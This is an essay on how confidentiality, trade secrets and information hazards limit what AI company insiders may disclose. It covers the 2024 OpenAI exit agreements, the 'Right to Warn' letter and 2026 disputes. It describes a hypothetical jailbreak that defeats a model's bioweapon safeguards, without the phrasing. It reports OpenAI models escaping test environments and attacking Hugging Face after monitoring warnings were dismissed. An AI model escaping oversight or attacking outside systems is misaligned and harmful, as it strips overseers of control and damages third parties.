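# Confidentiality, trade secrets and information hazards as limits on what AI insiders may disclose

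## What confidentiality protects, and when a warning may override it

People who build or test AI models often learn of a system's dangers before anyone else does. These AI insiders (current or former employees, contractors and evaluators with non-public knowledge of a company's systems or conduct) usually owe the company secrecy. That duty becomes a problem when an insider comes to believe that the public or a regulator ought to know about a danger, because outsiders have few other ways of finding out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and named legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators among the remedies.

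An invented example shows the decision such a person faces. An AI company hires an outside evaluator to test a model three weeks before its release. The evaluator finds a way of phrasing requests that defeats the model's safeguards. In 40 of 50 trials, the model then gives correct help with a step that has stopped most amateurs from making a biological weapon. The evaluator tells the company's safety team, but managers disagree about how serious the result is and keep the release date. The evaluator has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal confidential information, and has no reason to think anyone outside the company knows about the result.

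What the evaluator knows has four parts:

- the existence of the danger, which is simply that the model gives dangerous help;
- its size, meaning how often the help is correct and how much it would add to what an amateur could do alone;
- the evidence, which consists of test logs and transcripts;
- the method, meaning the phrasing that defeats the safeguards and the answers it produces.

If a regulator believed the evaluator, the regulator could delay the release knowing only that the problem exists and how large it is. An attacker would want the method. The evidence is harder to share safely, because the transcripts that would persuade a sceptical official also contain the requests and the model's answers.

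### Four grounds for silence

The evaluator's promise is the most obvious reason to say nothing. Confidential information is anything non-public that a person has promised, or is legally required, to keep to themselves. An NDA can cover nearly everything the evaluator saw, including trivial and embarrassing facts. Because the duty comes from the promise, it holds whether or not disclosure would hurt anyone, and the company can end it at any time by releasing the evaluator from the agreement.

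A company may also own information as a trade secret if it takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret and the secrecy gives it economic value. Typical examples are training techniques and a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Trade secret law applies even to people who promised nothing, such as a rival who steals the files, though American statutes exempt some confidential reports to officials. It is doubtful how far the evaluator's finding qualifies as a trade secret. A competitor who learned that the model helps with weapons could not build a better model from that fact. The company would lose money if the finding came out, but the loss would come from customers and regulators learning of a defect.

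In practice, companies can apply both grounds very broadly. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes how claims of ownership shield algorithms from scrutiny, and how American courts have even denied defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. The paper also counts Christopher Wylie among the first technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking NDAs. Wylie had worked at Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, and revealed that it had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles, after which federal inquiries followed.

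A third ground for confidentiality depends only on the harm that disclosure could cause. Some true information is dangerous to spread, whoever holds it and whatever they have signed. A hobbyist who found the same phrasing at home would owe the company nothing, but would have as strong a reason as the evaluator to keep it off the internet. Nobody can waive this ground, because no contract or owner created it. It weakens only when the facts change, for example when engineers repair the flaw.

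Governments also classify information when officials judge that its release would damage national security, and people with authorised access then face penalties, often criminal ones, for revealing it. The evaluator would be bound by these rules if they tested the model against classified weapons data or worked for a government body that did. Classification is again justified by the consequences of disclosure, but officials decide what those consequences are, so an evaluator with a security clearance who thinks a classified fact is harmless still has no legal right to publish it.

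### Bostrom's information hazards

The standard account of how true information can be dangerous is *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011). It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom starts from a general presumption in favour of knowledge, so anyone who wants to keep a truth hidden has to give a reason. Societies already accept exceptions to this presumption when they protect military secrets, the anonymity of patients and the trade secrets of firms.

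Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by how the information is conveyed. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The evaluator's phrasing and the model's answers are data hazards. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without such details. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, and showing that something is possible encourages others to try it. If the evaluator announces that some phrasing defeats the safeguards, attackers learn that a search for it would succeed.

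An *attention hazard* can arise even from facts that are already public, because an adversary has to work out which of the countless ways to do harm are worth pursuing. In Bostrom's example, experts who concentrate their public discussion on viral attacks may steer an adversary towards viruses and away from conventional explosives. So "anyone could have looked this up" is an incomplete defence of a disclosure. Clumsy attempts to suppress information also draw attention. Bostrom cites Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A company that sued the evaluator in open court would likewise tell attackers that there was something to find.

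The *signalling hazard* concerns what a statement reveals about the person who makes it. Some subjects attract cranks, and serious researchers avoid them for fear of looking like cranks too. Bostrom argued that this unfairly damages individuals' reputations and deprives society of its ablest people's work on important questions. Warnings about catastrophic AI carry both risks. An evaluator may hold back a sound finding because the last person to raise a similar alarm looked like a crank.

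Two features of Bostrom's scheme limit its use as an argument for silence. First, the harm can fall on anyone. Bostrom listed an *intellectual property hazard*, the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's knowledge and weakens its competitive position, and remarked that a criminal also faces an information hazard when the police may learn where he is. In the same sense, a company about to release a dangerous model faces one if a regulator may hear about it. Showing that a disclosure is hazardous therefore requires saying to whom. Second, Bostrom catalogued the harms but expressly declined to estimate how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. His types therefore help an insider see which part of a warning is dangerous, but not decide whether to give it.

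Applied to the evaluator's four pieces of knowledge, the grounds come apart.

| What the evaluator knows | The promise (NDA) | Ownership (trade secret) | Consequences (information hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the danger | Applies | Weak: a rival can build nothing from it | Idea and attention hazards, usually modest |
| Size | Applies | Weak to moderate: scores reveal something about performance | Attention hazard, greater if the figure is striking |
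| Evidence | Applies | Moderate: logs may show unreleased features | Data hazard wherever transcripts include the answers |
| Method | Applies | Moderate: it may expose how the safeguards work | Data hazard at full strength |

The confidentiality promise covers all four rows equally, but the hazard increases as more detail is disclosed. A warning that reveals only existence and size could therefore be nearly harmless and still break the contract.

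### Why a promise of secrecy binds, and where it gives out

*Four Arguments for Confidentiality* (Lee, 2011) condenses for students the philosopher Sissela Bok's four reasons for respecting confidences. First, people need control over personal information for privacy and protection against danger. Second, sharing secrets has value in relationships. Third, a pledge of silence creates an obligation because whoever makes it gives up some of their freedom of action. Fourth, professional secrecy carries extra weight because people confide in doctors and lawyers who keep quiet, which is useful to individuals and to society.

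The reasons drawn from privacy and relationships apply to people, not companies. They still protect a company's staff, so they count against a warning that names a junior engineer or reproduces colleagues' messages. The pledge of confidentiality applies to the evaluator in full. So does the argument from usefulness, which may be the best case for an evaluator's silence. If companies expected evaluators to leak, they would stop inviting them in, and more models would be released untested. The American Bar Association defends lawyers' secrecy in the same way, arguing in the preamble to its model rules of conduct that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and so to heed the law, when they know their communications will stay private.

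Each of these reasons implies its own limits. A signer can give up some of their own freedom of action, but not the safety of people who never signed. The argument from usefulness fails where secrecy defeats its own purpose. The public benefits from confidential testing because testers find dangerous models before release, and it gains nothing if a tester finds one and stands by while it is released. There is also some reason to scrutinize who claims a duty of confidentiality. Bok (1983), in *The Limits of Confidentiality*, observed that accountants, bankers and social workers had joined doctors, lawyers and priests in invoking it, in part to strengthen their claim to professional status.

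The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for when engineers and other workers in large corporations may or must go public about a product they know is unsafe (quoted in full in Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions*, 2006). Going public is morally *permitted* if the product will do serious and considerable harm, the workers have told their superiors, and, having got no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company up to the board of directors. It is *obligatory* only if the worker also has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* presents a later version, which also covers harm from a company's policies, as the standard framework in business ethics.

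Whistleblowing can be permissible without being a duty because of what happens to whistleblowers. Employers demote, bully and fire them, and some go to prison. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that these harms make people hesitate to call whistleblowing obligatory at all. De George asks people to accept them only when doing so is likely to achieve something.

By this standard, the evaluator is not yet permitted to go public. The harm is grave and the safety team knows about it, but nobody has told the board, and an outside contractor may have no way to reach the board. The conditions also assume that the product *will* cause harm, whereas the model will hurt people only if somebody misuses it. Other definitions are broader. Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* counts disclosures of misconduct that poses even a potential danger to the public interest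 as whistleblowing.

The philosopher Michael Davis raised a serious objection to the harm-prevention view: it fits badly with whistleblowers whom most people admire. His test case was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The astronauts were already dead, so his testimony could not prevent the harm, and Davis looked for another justification. According to Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, justification in the harm-prevention view depends on whether the whistleblower sets off a process that averts serious harm, while in Davis's view it depends on how guilt is distributed. Davis holds that insiders should speak when silence would make them complicit in a wrong to which their work contributes.

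Defenders of De George can answer that his conditions are meant to be sufficient for a justified disclosure, so a case outside them may have some other justification, and that Boisjoly's testimony could help to prevent the next accident. The reply is fair, but it means that an insider who fails the conditions may still be justified in disclosing. Davis's point about complicity also has some force for the evaluator, whose name on a test report may help the company present the model as independently checked. But the aim of avoiding complicity sets no limit on what to reveal. An evaluator could escape all complicity by posting the full transcripts online, and so give dangerous information to the people the warning was about. Any rule for AI insiders therefore has to count the harm that the disclosure itself may do.

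De George's demand for documented evidence becomes harder to meet for the same reason. Publishing the proof would spread the hazard, but an evaluator who withholds it is easy to dismiss. Warners face this credibility dilemma whenever showing their evidence would be harmful or unlawful. However, De George's wording requires evidence that *would* convince an impartial observer, without requiring that everyone see it. Logs that a single qualified official has inspected privately could therefore satisfy it.

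### Two professions that already allow a breach

Therapists and lawyers depend on secrecy more than most people, and American law and professional rules allow both to break it to save lives. The leading decision on therapists is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told the psychologist Lawrence Moore in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman, whom Moore could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore wrote to the campus police asking for help in having Poddar committed. Officers took Poddar into custody, thought him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then asked the police to return the letter, had Moore's notes destroyed and ordered that no one take further steps to detain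 Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

The court ruled that the parents could sue the therapists for failing to warn. It held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that may mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, or notifying the police. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," wrote Justice Mathew Tobriner for the majority. But the therapist may disclose a confidence only when necessary to avert the danger, and must do so discreetly, preserving as much of the patient's privacy as the situation allows.

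Professional associations had argued that therapists cannot predict violence reliably and tend to overpredict it. The majority answered that therapists need only show the skill of a reasonable practitioner, and accepted that saving lives would mean some unnecessary warnings. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing, and he doubted that the law should require them to do more than tell the police. The disagreement matters for AI because forecasts of misuse are at least as uncertain, and insiders may also have told one authority and seen nothing happen.

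*Tarasoff* does not give the evaluator a legal duty. The court based the therapist's duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and the case involved one identifiable victim. Another difference counts against disclosure, because the evaluator's warning could teach others how to cause harm, which a warning to Tarasoff would not have done.

The lawyers' rule is closer to the evaluator's problem, because the client may be a company and the victims may be strangers. Under the ABA's *Rule 1.6*, a lawyer must not reveal information about a client's case without informed consent, apart from a short list of exceptions. Paragraph (b)(1) lets the lawyer disclose information, but only as much as he or she reasonably believes is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The Oregon State Bar's guidance for its members quotes the ABA's example of a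 lawyer who learns that a client has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if people who drink the water face a present and substantial risk of a life-threatening or debilitating disease, and if disclosure is necessary to remove the threat or reduce the number of victims.

Until August 2001, the ABA rule also required the death or injury to be imminent. In FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers' Competing Obligations*, the legal scholar Michael Dorf explained why the ABA dropped this requirement, using the example of an imaginary company that dumps plutonium. The poison might take years to reach the groundwater and kill people, and under the old wording a lawyer who foresaw the deaths had to keep quiet. The first serious misuse of an AI model could likewise come months or years after its release.

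The ABA's wording lets lawyers choose whether to disclose, and its rules bar discipline for those who stay silent. Some states require disclosure. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* points out that the Illinois version is mandatory, as is North Dakota's, set out in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016). All these versions require reasonable certainty, a standard the evaluator might not meet because the harm depends on what a stranger does with the model. In *Disclosing the Danger*, Flatt argued that the exception could extend to greenhouse gas emissions, where the harm has many causes and is spread across many people. An exception that wide would probably cover a dangerous AI model too, but it would also cover so much ordinary business that clients might stop confiding in their lawyers.

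### Three questions for a warning

Although the court, the ABA and De George were addressing different people, their conditions overlap enough to yield three questions for an AI insider.

*Is disclosure necessary?* Lawyers and therapists may break a confidence only when nothing less will prevent the harm. The comment to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 240 1.6* advises a lawyer to try first to dissuade the client, much as De George tells the worker to go to the board. The evaluator should therefore press the matter inside the company, beyond the safety team if possible. But with three weeks left, the evaluator need not wait for every internal process to finish. An appeal to the board will not prevent the release if the board next meets afterward. The evaluator should also consider whether each piece of information needs to be disclosed, since revealing that the danger exists may be enough.

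*Is this audience the narrowest that can act?* The lawyer in the ABA's example tells the authorities about the poisoned water and does not need to call a newspaper. According to the ABA's *Formal Opinion 473* (2016), even a lawyer under a court order should try to restrict the information to the court and people who need to know it. A narrow audience keeps most of the promise of confidentiality intact and keeps hazardous information away from attackers. The audience must also be able to act on the warning. The campus police in Berkeley were a discreet choice, but they let Poddar go. For the evaluator, an official who can delay the release, or quickly reach someone who can, comes before a journalist. A journalist becomes an option if no such official exists or the official does nothing.

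A warning should give the least detail that will move its audience to act. In ordinary professional ethics, this limit protects the client. With an information hazard, it also protects the public, so the amount of detail in a published warning matters a great deal. The right amount depends on the audience. The company's engineers need the method because they cannot repair the safeguards without it. A regulator may act once it knows that the danger exists and how large it is, and if it doubts either, the evaluator can show it redacted logs in private. The public needs to know at most that the danger exists and roughly how large it is.

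An evaluator who can answer yes to all three questions has a strong moral case for speaking. But the NDA remains in force, and the company can still sue unless a law protects the report.

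## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter, 2024

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement in addition to an ordinary NDA. Such an agreement forbids criticism of a company even when the criticism rests on public facts. The journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit papers in Vox on 17 May, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted on his blog the same day. The papers barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned as part of their pay. Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

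Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the exit agreement. He had resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly in building AI systems generally smarter than people. The blogger Zvi reprinted his statement explaining the refusal in *OpenAI #8*. From the paperwork and his exchanges with the company, Kokotajlo understood that he would lose his equity, worth nearly $2 million, in 60 days unless he signed. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak in future mattered more, and he told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical.

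The employee's promise is the only ground for silence that could support such a contract, because criticism drawn from public facts reveals no trade secret and gives an attacker nothing new. That promise was weak, since OpenAI asked for it after the employee had done the work and put pay already earned at risk to get it. The ban on mentioning the agreement also misled outsiders, who could not tell whether former staff who didn't criticize the company were content or bound by the agreement.

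*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the apology that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a day after Piper's article. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Piper then reported that Altman's signature appeared on papers giving the company broad power over employees' equity. The assurance that OpenAI had never used the provision is also weaker than it sounds, because people who believe such a threat sign and keep quiet, so the company has no reason to carry it out.

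On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested units whether or not they had signed, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism. But William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that the company had not said whether it might still exclude its critics from selling their equity. Shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation, so a former employee could keep the equity and still have reason to stay silent.

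On 4 June, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities and risks that outsiders do not, and have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Current and former staff, they wrote, were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. Whistleblower law did not help much, because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

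Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind and previously at Anthropic, signed by name. He said he had nothing to warn about at either company and wanted to show that the demand was not aimed only at OpenAI.

A separate complaint became public in July. Whistleblowers had written to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said that the agreements could have penalized workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and had made workers waive their right to federal whistleblower payments. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that the NDAs appeared to require staff to get permission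 before approaching a regulator. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such reports.

The SEC complaint concerns a narrower right than the open letter does, and one that is easier to defend because a regulator can receive a report in private. A contract that prevents such a report mainly protects the company from the regulator.

### The four principles

Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* defines terms that the letter leaves undefined. A *risk-related concern* is an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. *Intellectual property and trade secrets* are information about how a company's internal systems work that another organisation could use to copy them, reducing the company's competitive advantage. *Confidential information* is anything non-public about the company, including trade secrets but also internal discussions and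 details of safety systems that give no competitive edge. Each of the letter's four principles permits disclosure of a different part of this material to a different audience.

**Criticism.** The company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, nor would it withhold vested economic benefits as punishment for such criticism. In Saunders's scheme, this principle covers public information and personal opinions that reveal nothing confidential. It directly addresses the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements and does not require a company to give up any secrets.

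**Anonymous reporting.** The company would set up a process for current and former staff to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Staff would have to be able to verify that the process was anonymous. They could disclose any relevant confidential information, including trade secrets, because there would be few recipients and the independent organisation would have a duty to protect it.

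Saunders illustrates this with an imaginary company, AICorp. In the good version, a report goes simultaneously to every board member, to a technical expert in a government body, and to a regulator if the matter is relevant to it. In a bad version, a phone line leads to one board member, who can identify the caller and may want to hide anything embarrassing. Saunders also describes how an employee could abuse the process by submitting intellectual property unrelated to any concern in the hope that it will leak.

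Saunders imagines the independent organisation announcing that it has received several confidential concerns, cannot share the details, and believes the company is behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. This would be an abstracted disclosure, which warns of a danger without explaining how to produce it. The organisation's reputation would make the warning credible without the evidence, which a single employee's reputation can seldom do.

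Under the letter's principle of open criticism, a company would also let staff raise risk-related concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. This exception is the letter's main concession to employers, because it lets a company keep its methods from competitors even when an employee thinks they are dangerous. In raising their concerns, staff could disclose anything else the company calls confidential. Saunders gives the example of a company whose staff openly tell one another that they do not care whether its AI systems make fair decisions. A broad NDA would forbid an employee to repeat this in public, even though it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

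The other examples show that the principle protects less than "open criticism" might suggest. AICorp invites staff to post every month about their work on safety, "warts and all". An employee, Eve, uses the invitation to complain about her manager. Saunders counts this as a misuse because the complaint is unrelated to the systems she is developing. AICorp also misbehaves if it quietly reprimands everyone who posts something negative, since the public would then see only praise and mistake it for the staff's honest view.

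Saunders's definitions work well for office talk and source code but badly for dangerous information. The phrasing the evaluator found would not help a rival copy the model, so it is not intellectual property in Saunders's sense, and the exception for trade secrets would not cover it. That exception protects the company's competitive position, and nothing in this principle protects the public from an information hazard.

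The concession also limits what insiders can say in a warning. For example, a new training method might make a model's reasoning unreadable to the people who monitor it. The method would be both a trade secret and the cause of the danger. An employee could still tell the public that monitoring had become unreliable but could not explain why, so the company could deny it with little risk of being contradicted.

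**Last resort.** The company would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. This time the signatories made no exception for trade secrets, and Saunders lists all confidential information related to a concern as covered. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first. Until then, they claimed the freedom to go straight to the public.

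Two examples of this principle again involve Eve. In the first, AICorp's rules give the company 30 days to say how it will deal with a concern. Eve reports hers, hears nothing for 30 days, and speaks to a reporter while keeping confidential details to a minimum. In the second, she ignores a working process and posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property. Few people would disagree with Saunders about either case, so the examples do little to test the principle. It would be harder to apply if AICorp replied on the twenty-ninth day that its experts had considered the matter and disagreed with her, or if, as in the evaluator's case, the release came before the 30 days were up.

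### The case against the letter

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, replied to the signatories in a message that Zvi quotes. He agreed that most fields with risk management develop some protection for whistleblowers. But he argued that leaks from a leading AI company can be "outright dangerous" however good the motive, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they saw fit. He would have accepted a narrower request to protect discussions about risk that use no confidential material.

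Achiam also worried about trust. By his account, company leaders had for years let staff talk in public about AI catastrophe, on the sole condition that they did not share confidential information. If staff broke that condition, leaders might stop letting them speak. Leaks would also affect safety work inside a company. An engineer who expects a blunt message about a failed test to reach a newspaper will write a vaguer one, or send it to fewer colleagues. Managers may keep the safety team out of meetings, so that the people most likely to recognise a danger hear about it last. Zvi describes a related fear, that companies will stop hiring people who threaten to leak.

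Staff can also be wrong about a risk. A researcher on one team sees part of the evidence and may not know that another team has already fixed the problem. In a company of many hundreds, the person who decides to publish is likely to be one of the most alarmed. This makes the letter's phrase "after other processes have failed" a serious weakness. The signatories did not say who decides that a process has failed, how long it should take, or whether a reasoned refusal counts as failure, so in practice the discloser decides.

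Some of this overstates what the letter asked for. At a company with an adequate process, staff would have had to use it before going public, so they would not have had carte blanche. Achiam was more accurate about companies without one, where staff could have gone public at once. Staff would also have judged for themselves whether an existing process was adequate.

His narrower alternative has a larger problem, because a rule that lets staff raise general alarm but forbids them to give specific facts will keep putting them in the credibility dilemma. This was visible on the day the letter appeared. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), the journalist Casey Newton complained that the group offered few details. He found one specific allegation, in Kokotajlo's interview with The New York Times, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of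 OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Newton noted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. He expected that readers who already feared AI would feel confirmed, and that sceptics would see another warning without evidence.

The anonymous process could address the worry about misjudgement, because an independent body with technical expertise could tell an employee that a fear is mistaken, or confirm it with more authority than the employee has. Companies have a reason to build a good process, since it would make public disclosure rarer. On candour, Saunders argues that a company is healthier if staff can discuss small concerns openly than if it covers them up and the cover-up becomes the bigger story. This is plausible for minor failings, but it does not address the concern of an engineer who would rather not be quoted.

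Zvi thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial and doubted the fourth. He suggested that some rules are best left in place and broken only in extreme cases, by people who then accept the consequences, and he called this a duty to warn rather than a right. The threat of punishment would deter frivolous leaks, but it would also deter people with a mortgage and no savings, however good their evidence, so willingness to accept punishment is a poor measure of whether a warning is sound. It would be better to define failure by a deadline and by the seriousness of the danger, and to bar anyone from publishing methods of causing harm.

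### What the companies put in writing

OpenAI had opened an anonymous reporting channel, its Integrity Line, in April 2024, the month Kokotajlo resigned. In October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns, which told staff they had a responsibility to speak up about suspected misconduct (OpenAI, 2024). Transformer found the policy general, with few specific guarantees, and pointed out that most OpenAI staff work "at will", which in the US means an employer can usually dismiss them without giving a reason.

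A much fuller version followed on 12 January 2026. The policy (OpenAI, 2026) now covers "AI safety concerns" separately from misconduct and defines them as good-faith concerns that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Raising such a concern doesn't require alleging a breach of law, which meets one of the letter's complaints about whistleblower statutes. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the AI whistleblower campaign group AIWI, called it the most comprehensive policy among the leading AI companies. The policy gives staff much of what the four principles call for on reporting to authorities, but very little on speaking in public.

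| What the letter asked for | OpenAI's position by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism | Most former staff released from non-disparagement terms in 2024; no retaliation for concerns raised in good faith |
| Anonymous reports to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous reports to the company's compliance team, which may pass them to a board committee; staff may go to authorities without telling the company |
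| Public discussion of concerns, trade secrets excepted | Unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, including the media, counts as misconduct |
| No retaliation for public disclosure after other processes fail | No general protection; a note for EU staff says that the law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances |

In the post that introduced the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it said remains forbidden, apart from legally protected disclosures, because its technology matters to American national security. The signatories had accepted the same distinction, but the policy forbids the unauthorised release of *confidential information*, which is a much wider category. Everything that Saunders placed between concerns and trade secrets, such as a careless remark in a meeting or a safety check that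 nobody carried out, may go to a government agency but not to a newspaper. National security explains why a company would guard the design of its models, but it is a poor reason to guard a careless remark.

The process for safety concerns is also looser than the one for misconduct. People who report misconduct should normally get an update within 30 days, while those who report a safety concern are told only when the review has ended, and no deadline is set. The review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation, checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The compliance team may close the matter by finding that they are. An employee who thinks senior managers have all the facts and are still taking too great a risk may get no further.

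The European note in OpenAI's policy partly addresses the complaint that nobody can define a failed process. Under EU whistleblower law, people may be protected if they go public after reporting a breach and seeing no appropriate action within the legal deadline. They may also be protected if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public interest is imminent or manifest, or that involving an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The discloser still makes the first judgement, but a court can later decide whether it was reasonable.

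Anthropic has published a narrower document. AIWI reports that it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety commitments, and that Anthropic says other policies, not yet public at the time, deal with other misconduct. An employee could therefore use the document to report that Anthropic had broken its commitments, but not to argue that the commitments were too weak.

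### Disputes under the new policies

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, the company said she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denied. OpenAI also said the decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised, according to TechSpot. The public evidence does not settle who is right, but the case shows why it is hard to check whether an employer has kept a promise not to retaliate. The employer may have another reason for a dismissal or only claim to have one, and the personnel records that might settle the matter are also confidential.

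*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) describes the kind of danger the letter was meant to address. Two employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no further safeguards followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with other organisations. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reports.

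The emails do not prove that better monitoring would have stopped the attack, and a newspaper looking back after a disaster will naturally find the warnings that came true. But they show a case that Saunders's example of Eve leaves out. Eve went to a reporter because nobody had answered her, whereas these employees got an answer. The internal process worked if it only had to answer them, but failed if it also had to keep a serious risk from going unaddressed for the sake of a schedule. An independent body of the kind the letter proposed could have judged the dispute between the employees and executives who had a release date to meet.

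The newspaper reported from the emails that a safeguard was inadequate and that managers had declined to improve it. This information would not help a rival copy a model and was of little use to attackers. The letter's principle of open criticism would have allowed the employees to disclose it publicly before the attack. Unauthorised disclosure to the press is misconduct under OpenAI's policy, and the workers who spoke to The New York Times did so without permission.

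Days after that report, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI had given an outside evaluator, METR, access to internal records. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for that work. He said OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR, without telling him what he had done wrong. Balesni said he had never shared intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

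OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said all three had broken policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further specifics. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

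If that is accurate, he had tried to separate concerns from trade secrets, as both Saunders and OpenAI do. But "sensitive information" can cover more than either man may mean by intellectual property, and the company decides what falls under it. An employee who redacts a document carefully can still lose their job because the employer would have redacted more. The three researchers warned that their dismissals were already discouraging former colleagues from speaking.

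On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on new models in place until independent oversight exists. Their request has no legal force, and OpenAI can change its policy on raising concerns at any time, within any legal limits.

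## Whistleblower laws and bills: telling safety facts from trade secrets

American law limits company policies only piecemeal. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, no federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies by default, although separate laws cover railway workers, food-processing staff and others. California, where most leading AI developers have their headquarters, protects workers who report a breach of any law to the government or inside their company.

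Laws like these bar employers from punishing people who make certain reports, called protected disclosures. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 separately addresses whether a company can sue over trade secrets in a report.

### The Defend Trade Secrets Act

*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the official text of the federal criminal code on govinfo, sets out the Act's immunity. It protects an individual from civil and criminal liability under any federal or state trade secret law, but only if the disclosure meets every part of a short test.

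- It must be *in confidence*. A press interview fails, and so does a letter to an official with a copy to a journalist.
- It must go *to a federal, state or local government official, or to an attorney*. The insider may reach the official indirectly, for example through a lawyer. Journalists, outside researchers and foreign officials are not on the list, so a report to the European Union's AI Office would fall outside it.
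- Its purpose must be *solely* to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Suspicion is enough, and the insider need not prove the violation. But someone who also hopes to impress a new employer loses the immunity.

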